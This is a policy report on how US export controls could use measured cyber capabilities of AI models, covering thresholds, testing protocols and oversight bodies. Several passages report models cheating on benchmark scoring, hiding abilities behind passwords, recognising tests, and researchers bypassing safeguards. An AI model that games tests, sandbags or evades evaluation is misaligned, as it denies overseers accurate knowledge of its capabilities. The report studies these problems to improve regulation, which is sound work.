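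Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy, arguing that the tests could give the government an early view of offensive cyber abilities it would want to keep private. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise in which the government would keep its detailed tests classified but publish a simpler computing or capability screen, so that developers know when a review applies to them. For an export entry, exporters would have to rely mostly on that public screen, because they classify their own products.

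BIS couldn't base a licence requirement on the June order alone, because the order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so BIS could still use ECRA to control exports of a model that the National Security Agency had designated.

A threshold based on a defined dangerous task is closer to the harm than one based on a score, but it is hard to define when a model "can" do the task. Suppose a model takes control of a fully updated server once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $50 in computing. A foreign intelligence service could expect one success for about $50,000, which is cheap. An entry covering any model that "can" do the task would include this model, but one requiring success in half of all attempts would not. The entry therefore needs to specify how many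 attempts and how much computing power the model gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can get better results from a model by using more computing power when it runs, and that this has become more important relative to initial training.

BIS could instead measure how much a model helps a person. Researchers would give one group of novices the model and a second group only existing tools, then compare how many in each group finish a task. Testing novices fits the 2023 executive order's concern about making weapons easier for non-experts to develop. But whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on whether the rule uses the ratio of the success rates or the difference between them. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 4% to 12% and experts' from 60% to 75%. The novices' rate triples but rises only 8 percentage points, while the experts' rate rises 15 points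 but is only 1.25 times as high. A threshold that required doubling the success rate would cover the model because of the novices' results, and one that required a 10-point gain would cover it because of the experts'.

The result also depends on which existing tools the comparison group can use. If the group can use last year's models, each new model may add only a little. Four successive models that each raised the success rate by 20% would together more than double it (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), without any one of them crossing a threshold of doubling. Comparing each model with a fixed set of older tools would avoid this, but over time the threshold would cover models that add nothing to what anyone can already obtain. A study of how much a model helps people would also miss a model that carries out the whole attack by itself.

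### Margins over open models and lists of names

The rule could cover only models that beat the best open-weight model by a set margin, such as 10 points. This would limit the control to abilities that people can't already download. The 2025 entry had no margin. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* summarises it as sparing closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". A margin would also spare closed models that are only slightly better. The threshold would rise whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model, so it would not become outdated as a fixed score does.

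The drawback is that foreign developers could move an American threshold. If a Chinese company published a model nearly as good as the best American one, the control would lapse for the American model. That is reasonable if the aim is to deny others an ability, since the ability would already be available. But the American model may still be much better at one dangerous task that the overall score hides, so the comparison should use a test of the ability that worries BIS. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as models and systems at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. That definition would suit an audit of leading companies, but it would be a poor export threshold because it would cover a model with high general performance and no dangerous ability.

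Exporters would have little to measure if the government listed the covered models by name, which is essentially what the June letters did for one company. The list could also reflect classified evidence. But it would not cover a model until officials had examined it, and it would need a rule for new versions, because a developer could change the weights slightly and sell the result under another name. BIS could use a list to record which models had crossed a published threshold.

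### The case for compute and the case for capability

Training compute avoids many of these problems. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold can trigger a risk assessment before training starts and affects few companies, because only a few can carry out frontier training runs.

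Knowing the number in advance matters less for an export licence than for the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. A developer usually needs a licence when it sends finished weights abroad, and by then it can test them. Deemed exports are an exception, because foreign engineers may work with the weights throughout training. A control that started only after a final test would not cover that period, but a compute threshold could apply from the start of training, based on the planned size of the run.

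Verification is also harder in practice than in principle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the jurisdictions it compares rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. The forum essay *Beyond the threshold* argues that a run of 10^26 operations either happened or did not, whereas capability thresholds rely on contested tests. This somewhat overstates the difference, because BIS never made clear whether the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning count as training. Even so, two people who agreed on the counting rules would be much more likely to agree on the number of operations than on a model's ability to attack a server.

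The argument for capability thresholds is that training compute is often a poor measure of a model's danger. In its 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, told BIS that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little threat, while better-performing models trained with less may pose far more. It recommended thresholds based on performance that would change as AI did. It also noted that CAISI, under its earlier name, had already drafted guidelines for assessing misuse risk by capability.

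The Center named no test or score, and it conceded that how a model's capability relates to the risk of harm can be unclear. Its proposal suited the 2024 rule poorly because that rule covered planned models, which nobody can test, but it suits an export control entry for finished model weights much better.

Efficient training is a more serious objection to compute. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that required 10^26 operations now would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier model below a compute threshold:

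- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a trained model into a larger one
- using more computing power when the model runs

BIS could limit the first three, but not the fourth, by counting the compute that went into the earlier models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers would have an incentive to stay under a compute threshold without reducing risk. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the history of Nvidia's A800 and H20 chips supports the warning. A capability test would create a similar incentive, although a developer that trained a model to do badly on a well-designed test might at least make it less dangerous.

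A capability threshold doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how the developer trained it. But it can only cover dangers that someone has thought to test for. Partly for this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as a trigger for pausing AI development. The objection is weaker for export controls because BIS normally writes entries for specific concerns. An entry about cyberattacks can serve its purpose without covering biological weapons.

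Several of these works recommend compute as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use it, if at all, to find developers that deserve closer examination. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it a trigger for further scrutiny and says the threshold needs a way to be updated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use capability tests to decide when to move the compute threshold. If BIS followed this approach, it should probably set the filter low. Some developers would then pay to test harmless models, but a high filter would leave dangerous models untested. BIS would also need different filters for different kinds of model, just as the 2023 order had a separate one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

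### The intrusion-software entries

BIS already controls some hacking tools by what they do. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The EAR definition covers software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's defences, and then to take or change data or alter how a program runs, as Wiley Rein explains in *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. The definition contains no number or test.

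The entries mainly cover the tools around intrusion software, such as programs that generate it or deliver it to a target, and the technology for developing it. In 2015, BIS proposed a rule to apply them, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, the rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada and sharply narrowed the licence exceptions.

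BIS received almost 300 comments, which it summarised in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items that governments wanted to control. They also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business, and warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to tell the company how to exploit it, even if the company needed that explanation to fix the flaw.

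The US government went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement instead of revising the proposal on its own, and negotiated three changes, which the group published in December 2017:

- The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control", to describe malicious tools more precisely.
- The technology entry excludes information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.
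- The software entry excludes products designed for, and limited to, basic updates and upgrades.

BIS adopted the revised text in an interim final rule in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to International Trade Insights, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that permits exports to most destinations. The exception restricts exports to certain government and private customers, and it does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission.

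One of these entries, 4D004, covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. A model fine-tuned specifically to write and deliver exploits might fall under it, if the model's weights counted as software. The entry fits a general-purpose model poorly, even one that learned to write exploits, because its developer did not design it for that purpose. This is the main reason to write a new entry based on measured ability instead of intended purpose.

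The exclusions from 2017 don't transfer easily to models either. A government can exempt a message about a vulnerability because the message has an identifiable purpose. But a hospital can use model weights to repair its network, and someone else can use the same weights to attack it. BIS would do better to copy the licence exception, which distinguishes between customers and uses, than to look for a defensive part of a model to exclude.

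### Encryption and key length

De Mooy wants the government to publish the AI equivalent of the bit lengths in its encryption rules. Those rules consider both what the software does and how long its key is. In general, software that uses conventional encryption to keep data confidential meets the main technical criterion if its key is longer than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker may have to try. Software that only checks a password or a digital signature falls outside the main control because it serves a different function.

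An exporter can read the key length from the program's design, much as Nvidia can calculate a chip's TPP. The program's maker can classify it without first having a team of attackers try to break it. Key length is therefore more like training compute than a capability test. De Mooy's example shows that the government can publish a security threshold without revealing its methods, but it doesn't provide a comparable number for cyber capability.

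The encryption rules also show how a threshold can become outdated. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Ordinary web browsers now use keys of 128 bits or more, yet the limit remains 56. BIS has dealt with this mainly by easing the requirements for mass-market products and by creating a broad licence exception. A capability threshold for AI models could likewise stay in force after it was outdated, and which models needed a licence would then depend in practice on the exceptions.

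### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written capability thresholds for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that crossing one of these thresholds requires the developer to strengthen its security and deployment controls, but that the companies' frameworks include little about who may obtain the capability. An export rule would have to specify who may obtain it.

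OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches that level if, with tools but without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers significant help with novel ones that could cause far greater damage.

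These definitions describe serious dangers well, and a company's own experts can argue about whether a model fits them, but an exporter facing penalties needs more precise ones. OpenAI's wording leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined, and Anthropic's does not put a number on "significant". The companies' thresholds also don't correspond to one another, so a rule that controlled every "Critical" model would cover Astra but not an equally capable model from a company that used different levels or had none.

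Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Under federal rules, a regulation that incorporates an outside document covers only the approved edition, so BIS could adopt OpenAI's April 2025 text without accepting later changes. BIS would then be enforcing wording that OpenAI might have abandoned. Letting developers decide whether their models have crossed the threshold would also penalise companies that are candid, because a company could avoid a licence requirement by not declaring that its model had crossed it.

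A designation can also be a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that the model required them. If that decision had automatically created an export licence requirement, Anthropic would have had a reason to wait for firmer evidence before tightening its safeguards.

BIS could still use private thresholds to gather information. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed in 2024 that developers forecast when models would gain certain dangerous abilities and report within five days any major improvements with immediate defence implications. BIS could require a developer to notify it when the developer applied its own highest level to a model, and BIS would then decide whether the model met the legal threshold. Developers would still have some incentive to delay the designation, but a duty to notify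 is a much smaller burden than a licence requirement.

### An illustrative entry

The text below combines a defined task, a compute filter and a margin over published models. BIS has not proposed it, and the numbers only show how the parts would work together.

As an illustration, a new entry, 4E0XX, could control the weights, in any file format, of AI models with advanced cyber capability. A model would meet the threshold if it completed at least 20 of the 50 tasks in a supplement to the entry. In each task, the model would have to take control of an isolated computer running current software through a flaw that the tester had not described to it. The tester would run the model without safeguards, supply the tools listed in the supplement, and spend at most $10,000 on computation per task. An exporter would have to test a model before export if training it and any model it is based on took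 more than 10^25 operations in total, or if the exporter had reason to believe that a smaller model would meet the threshold. The entry would not cover published weights or a model that led the best published model by fewer than five tasks. BIS would announce the best published model's result every six months. If someone modified covered weights, the entry would also cover the result until a test showed otherwise. An exporter would have to test any model trained on answers that someone had collected from a covered model for that purpose, regardless of its training compute.

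A closed model that completed 26 tasks would need a licence if the best published model completed 18. If another company then published a model that completed 23, the lead would shrink to three tasks and the requirement would end with BIS's next announcement. A full test could cost up to $500,000 in computation, which is modest for a frontier developer but not for a university laboratory. The filter of 10^25 operations matches the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

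#### A fine-tuned copy

Suppose a law firm lawfully obtains covered weights, uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune them on court filings, and wants to send the result to its office in Brazil. The note on derived models covers the new weights unless a test shows that they no longer meet the threshold. That seems right, since a little fine-tuning on court filings is unlikely to remove the model's ability to attack computers.

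The wording works less well if a developer fine-tunes the model to do badly at cyberattacks. If the new version completes only 12 tasks, it is no longer subject to the control, but a customer might restore the lost ability with some cheap training. The instruction to test "without safeguards" would not settle the matter, because the developer could argue that it removed the ability rather than merely adding a safeguard. BIS could fix the text by requiring the tester to try to restore the ability with a fixed amount of further training before running the test.

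A private copy of a published model would also need a test if its total training exceeded the filter. Under 4E091, such a copy could have remained uncontrolled because the additional training was small. The illustrative entry would control it if it reached 20 tasks and led the best published model by at least five, however little additional training that took.

#### A smaller model trained on the first one's outputs

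Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model contains none of the larger one's weights, so a rule on modified copies would not cover it, and its training may use far fewer than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around a compute threshold. The illustrative entry requires the small model to be tested but controls it only if it meets the same capability threshold as the larger one. A small model that learned only to summarise contracts would therefore not be controlled.

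Without the phrase "for that purpose," any model-written text in the training data would trigger the duty. Nearly every new model would then need a test, because the internet is full of such text. But the phrase could let a developer evade the duty by buying a collection of answers from someone who claimed to have gathered them for another reason.

The larger gap is jurisdiction, as it is for Chinese open-weight models. If a company in Shanghai collected an American model's answers over the internet and trained its own model on them in China, the EAR would not normally cover the new weights, and rewording the entry can't change that.

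#### A model with its safeguards removed

Removal of safeguards is easier for the entry to cover, because the tester has already run the model without them. If someone retrained covered weights to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, the modified weights would remain covered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore receive the same classification. A developer could not avoid the control by adding a classifier that a recipient of the weights could switch off.

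Under the same wording, good safeguards don't count in a developer's favor when it keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. They don't need to, because the entry covers only weights, which those customers never receive. For the same reason, the entry would not have addressed the problem in June, when researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards without obtaining its weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the June letter may have been aimed at the models' offensive outputs and not at AI models generally. To control those outputs, BIS would need a separate provision on remote use, with a test of the complete product, including its safeguards, as customers encounter it.

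## Whether capability can be measured well enough for a legal threshold

An exporter has to classify an item before shipping it, so under the illustrative entry 4E0XX, a developer would need to know in advance whether its model completes at least 20 of 50 tasks. Existing cyber tests can show whether a model meets a threshold like this if the model is far above or below it. They are often inconclusive for a model near the threshold, because results vary between attempts and depend on the tester's choices.

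### Ten attempts at one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

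Suppose an export entry covered any model that completes this attack in at least half of its attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether either version would be covered. The April version succeeded 3 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and the later one succeeded 6 times, which gives about 26% to 88%. Such an interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, and both ranges here include 50%. A model that truly succeeded half the time would score 3 or lower in about 17% of such tests and 6 or higher in about 38%.

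The two scores are not firm evidence that the later checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two versions were equally good, about a quarter of such comparisons could still show a gap of three or more in either direction. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the April version never completed and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

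More attempts would narrow the intervals. If a model completes 60% of its attempts, it takes roughly 92 attempts (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²) for the interval to just exclude 50%. But a model with a true rate of 60% will score below 60% about half the time, so a tester needs more attempts to have a good chance of excluding 50%. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance.

| True completion rate | Attempts needed |
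|---:|---:|
| 30% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used them all would cost $500, and 194 attempts would cost $97,000, which a frontier developer can afford. The 4,900 attempts for a model at 52% would cost about $2.5 million, and a model closer to the threshold would need even more attempts. A rule therefore has to specify what happens to a model whose test is inconclusive.

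All of those attempts would also be against a single network. A model might do well because it is good at exploiting that network's particular weaknesses. Testers need many different networks to learn how a model performs against company networks in general, and AISI had two.

Testers could get more information from each attempt by counting completed steps. The average count is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor basis for a rule about completed attacks. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18. A model that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average without ever taking over the network.

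A developer could also take advantage of the randomness. A model with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of completing fewer than half of ten attempts. If the developer ran the test five times, it would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one result below half. The rule would have to count every attempt, including those in runs the developer called practice.

### How test conditions change the result

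Repeating a test does not help if two testers run it differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model must work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each came from a different harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its tools and memory. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model.

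Under a legal threshold of 80%, Astra's classification would depend on which harness was used. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. For export controls, the higher score may be more relevant, because a capable foreign buyer would use the best harness it could find or build. The buyer may also build a better one after the export.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The lowest estimate counts those attempts as failures, and the highest counts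 them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

With a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, the model would be well below the line on the first figure and well above it on the other two. Scoring cheating as failure is the obvious choice if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do the assigned work. It is less obvious in a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the scoring computer has shown that it can hack, even though it has not done the assigned task.

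The amount of computing power the tester allows also affects the result. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, it completed the sixth every time too. A rule covering models that reliably complete all six would therefore cover GPT-5.5 only if it were tested without the limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more.

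BIS would have to choose which attacker it is worried about and set the testing budget to match. A low budget understates what a well-funded intelligence service could do with a model, while a very high one could extend controls to models that are dangerous only in the hands of someone who can spend millions of dollars on an attack.

### Safeguards, further training and models that recognise tests

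Safeguards complicate the measurement because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. The illustrative entry has the tester switch safeguards off, but an outside tester usually needs the developer's help to do so. Without that help, the score reflects the developer's restrictions as well as the model's capability.

In a test for remote use, with the safeguards on, the result would depend on how hard the testers tried to get past them. Two governments and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way through. A failed attempt shows only that a particular tester did not succeed with the method and time they used.

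A test of the weights as shipped can also miss an ability that a recipient could bring out with a small amount of further training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password.

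Export testers could also train a model further to reveal what it can do, but they would need good examples, which are scarce for attacks that few people can carry out. They would also need to decide how much training to do, because a little may reveal an ability the model already had, while a lot may create a new one. Researchers have not agreed on how much training separates the two, so any fixed amount that BIS required would be somewhat arbitrary.

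Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Its results imply that, given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A simulated network with no staff or defenders is probably also easy to recognise as a test. Recognising a test doesn't lower a model's score unless the model also holds back, and the study did not measure whether models do so. But a legal threshold would give a developer, and perhaps a model trained to serve the developer's interests, a reason to prefer a low score.

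### Tests that become too easy

AISI's capture-the-flag tasks ask a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. On a separate set of tasks that AISI uses to estimate time horizons, the model completed the six longest on every attempt, even with a token limit. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task the model could complete.

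A test can still work for some thresholds when the best models complete every task. If an entry covers models that complete at least 60% of the tasks, a model that completes all of them is covered. But the test can't support a rule that covers models only if they beat open-weight models by a set margin, because a closed model and a weaker open one might both score 100%.

AISI's tests are also easier than many real attacks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On The Last Ones, the model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations. A BIS entry based on the current tests would control models that can take over weakly defended networks, which is a broader category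 than models that threaten hardened government systems. BIS might want the broader category, since many hospitals and small companies have weakly defended networks.

A threshold expressed in hours of human work is open to dispute because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed people on few of those. An exporter could challenge a 10-hour threshold by finding an expert who does the same tasks in six hours.

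In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the faster rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new one. A test that is difficult for models when BIS proposes a rule could be easy for them by the time the rule takes effect.

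### Who could do the measuring

Developers are in the best position to test their own models because they have the weights, the versions without safeguards and the engineers who know how to get the best performance from them. They can also test each new checkpoint as training continues, which matters because a model can change considerably while keeping its name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. But a developer that wants to export a model benefits from a low score, and could get one without falsifying anything, by using a basic harness or stopping early on a difficult task.

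An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a low score, unless the developer pays it and can choose a different one next time. The independent laboratory tests in the January 2026 chip rule are a precedent for outside testing. But testing a model for dangerous abilities is more open-ended than checking a chip's few known specifications, because the evaluator has to keep looking for better ways to bring those abilities out.

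Six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that commits them to audits, risk reviews and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary. It could make companies more used to outside testers, but an export rule would still have to define the test and set the consequences of failing it.

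AISI, a foreign organisation, has published some of the most detailed cyber results available. The June letter to Anthropic required a licence for access by any foreign person, so on its face it would have required one for AISI to keep testing the two models. An export rule would need an exception for approved foreign testers if BIS wanted to keep using their results.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most obvious American candidate to measure capability. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

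CAISI and BIS are both in the Commerce Department, which would make it easier to turn a test result into a classification. S&P Global reports that Under Secretary Kessler told Congress the government "makes its own independent assessments" of the risks of frontier models. But companies join CAISI's testing voluntarily, and Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post of CAISI director after four days, amid reported White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. A company that received an unfavourable result might reasonably question CAISI's independence.

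### The voluntary review under the June 2026 executive order

The executive order of 2 June gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead of CAISI. It called for a classified process to benchmark cyber capabilities and asked several agencies to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order therefore ties the designation to capability and does not mention training compute, but it names no test or score. It describes the benchmarking process as classified but does not expressly say that the threshold is, and it lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless refers to a "classified threshold", which is a natural assumption about a number produced by a classified process.

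Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. However, they would be less independent of the government, because they depend on the agencies whose standard they would be checking.

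A developer can take part in the review in three ways under the order:

- It can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be some time before the public one. The order calls the framework voluntary.

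According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It reportedly excludes open models. During the review, it would limit employees' access to the model and require high-security storage and detailed logs.

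If that account is right, the framework is broader than the order, which covers only cyber capabilities. "State of the art" is also a relative standard, so a model's status could change when a competitor releases a better one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models the framework includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. A developer outside the group that negotiated with the White House could ask about a particular model, but it could not design one to stay below the thresholds.

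Whether the review is voluntary in practice is disputed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to every other developer. It cites OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a later Axios report that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Kessler's warning to companies that don't follow the voluntary process supports its argument. This pressure makes the missing criteria more important to developers trying to predict what the government will do.

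CloudEagle's *US Commerce Department Now Requires National Security Review* (2026), a post by a software vendor, claims that the Commerce Department has made review mandatory for models above certain capability thresholds. This conflicts with the order, which says its section on frontier models does not authorise such a requirement, and with Forlini's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), which reported six days earlier that participation was voluntary. Without an official announcement behind it, the post is not good evidence that any mandatory threshold exists.

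### Making an uncertain measurement usable

BIS could avoid many of these problems by regulating the result of a defined procedure instead of a model's "true" capability. It does something similar for chips, where the rules for calculating TPP settle how to count operations and which ones to leave out. For a model, the protocol would have to fix at least:

- the exact file of weights under test
- the harness, the tools and the token budget
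- the number of attempts, all of which count
- the amount of further training the tester must try
- the treatment of refusals and cheating

A protocol of this kind would make results comparable but less realistic. AISI accepts the same trade-off when it limits tokens, knowing that the limit understates what models can do. BIS could partly compensate by setting the threshold below the capability level that concerns it. It would also need to update the protocol, since a good harness may become a poor one within a year.

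The protocol could allow for chance variation by having more than two outcomes. Suppose the threshold is success in half of attempts and the developer runs 200. BIS could treat a model with 87 or fewer successes as uncontrolled, require a licence at 113 or more, and review cases in between. A model with a true success rate of exactly half would have about a 4% chance of being treated as uncontrolled. One with a true rate of 60% would require a licence about 86% of the time and would otherwise nearly always go to review. The middle band would work much like the notification band in the 2023 chip rule, and it would spare developers from paying for thousands of extra attempts.

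#### A presumption the developer may rebut

If BIS adapted the foundry rule's presumption to models above a compute filter, it would have to decide how much evidence of failure is enough to rebut the presumption. Under the threshold that covers a model able to seize a server even once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that its model was below the threshold. This is because a model with a success rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row. At $50 an attempt, the test would cost $150,000, and the result would apply only to one harness and one set of instructions.

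A presumption would work better if BIS specified what rebuts it. Foundries can rely on an approved company's confirmation of a chip's transistor count, rather than having to prove that the chip is harmless. Similarly, a developer could rebut the presumption with a result below the threshold under the fixed protocol, confirmed by an approved laboratory. This would be weaker than proof that the model lacks the ability, but a developer could actually supply it.

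#### A safe harbour

Someone may later find a method that gets a much higher score from the same weights, which could mean that earlier exports had needed a licence. A safe harbour would protect a developer that followed the protocol, kept complete records and had no reason to doubt the result. If a new method put the model above the threshold, the licence requirement would apply only to future exports.

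The safe harbour should not cover a developer that knew of a better method and did not use it. BIS could also require developers to report later findings that cast doubt on a classification, much as Anthropic agreed in June to look for and report security risks. A safe harbour would protect only the exporter and would not bring back weights already sent abroad, which is a reason to set the threshold with some margin.

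#### A binding classification on request

The EAR give BIS 14 days to answer a classification request, which is little time to evaluate a model. CAISI would need to obtain the weights securely, run the protocol and perhaps try further training. The June order allows up to 30 days for its own review. BIS would probably need a longer deadline for models, and the rule would need to state what happens if BIS misses it. Otherwise an unanswered request could block a release as effectively as a denial.

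The ruling should bind BIS for a specific file of model weights, which the agency could identify by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A new checkpoint would need its own classification unless BIS allowed minor changes, such as fixing a fault unrelated to cyberattacks. BIS could still change the threshold by rule, or change a ruling for future exports if new evidence showed the model to be more capable than the test had indicated. A developer with a ruling would know its obligations on the day it shipped the model, which it could not determine from a private test with a result near the threshold.

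## The steps of a Commerce Department rulemaking

As of December 2026, BIS has not announced a rule on model capabilities, and the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, does not include one. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers November 2025 through October 2026. The closest item in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, is a proposed rule on export controls for "certain critical technologies".

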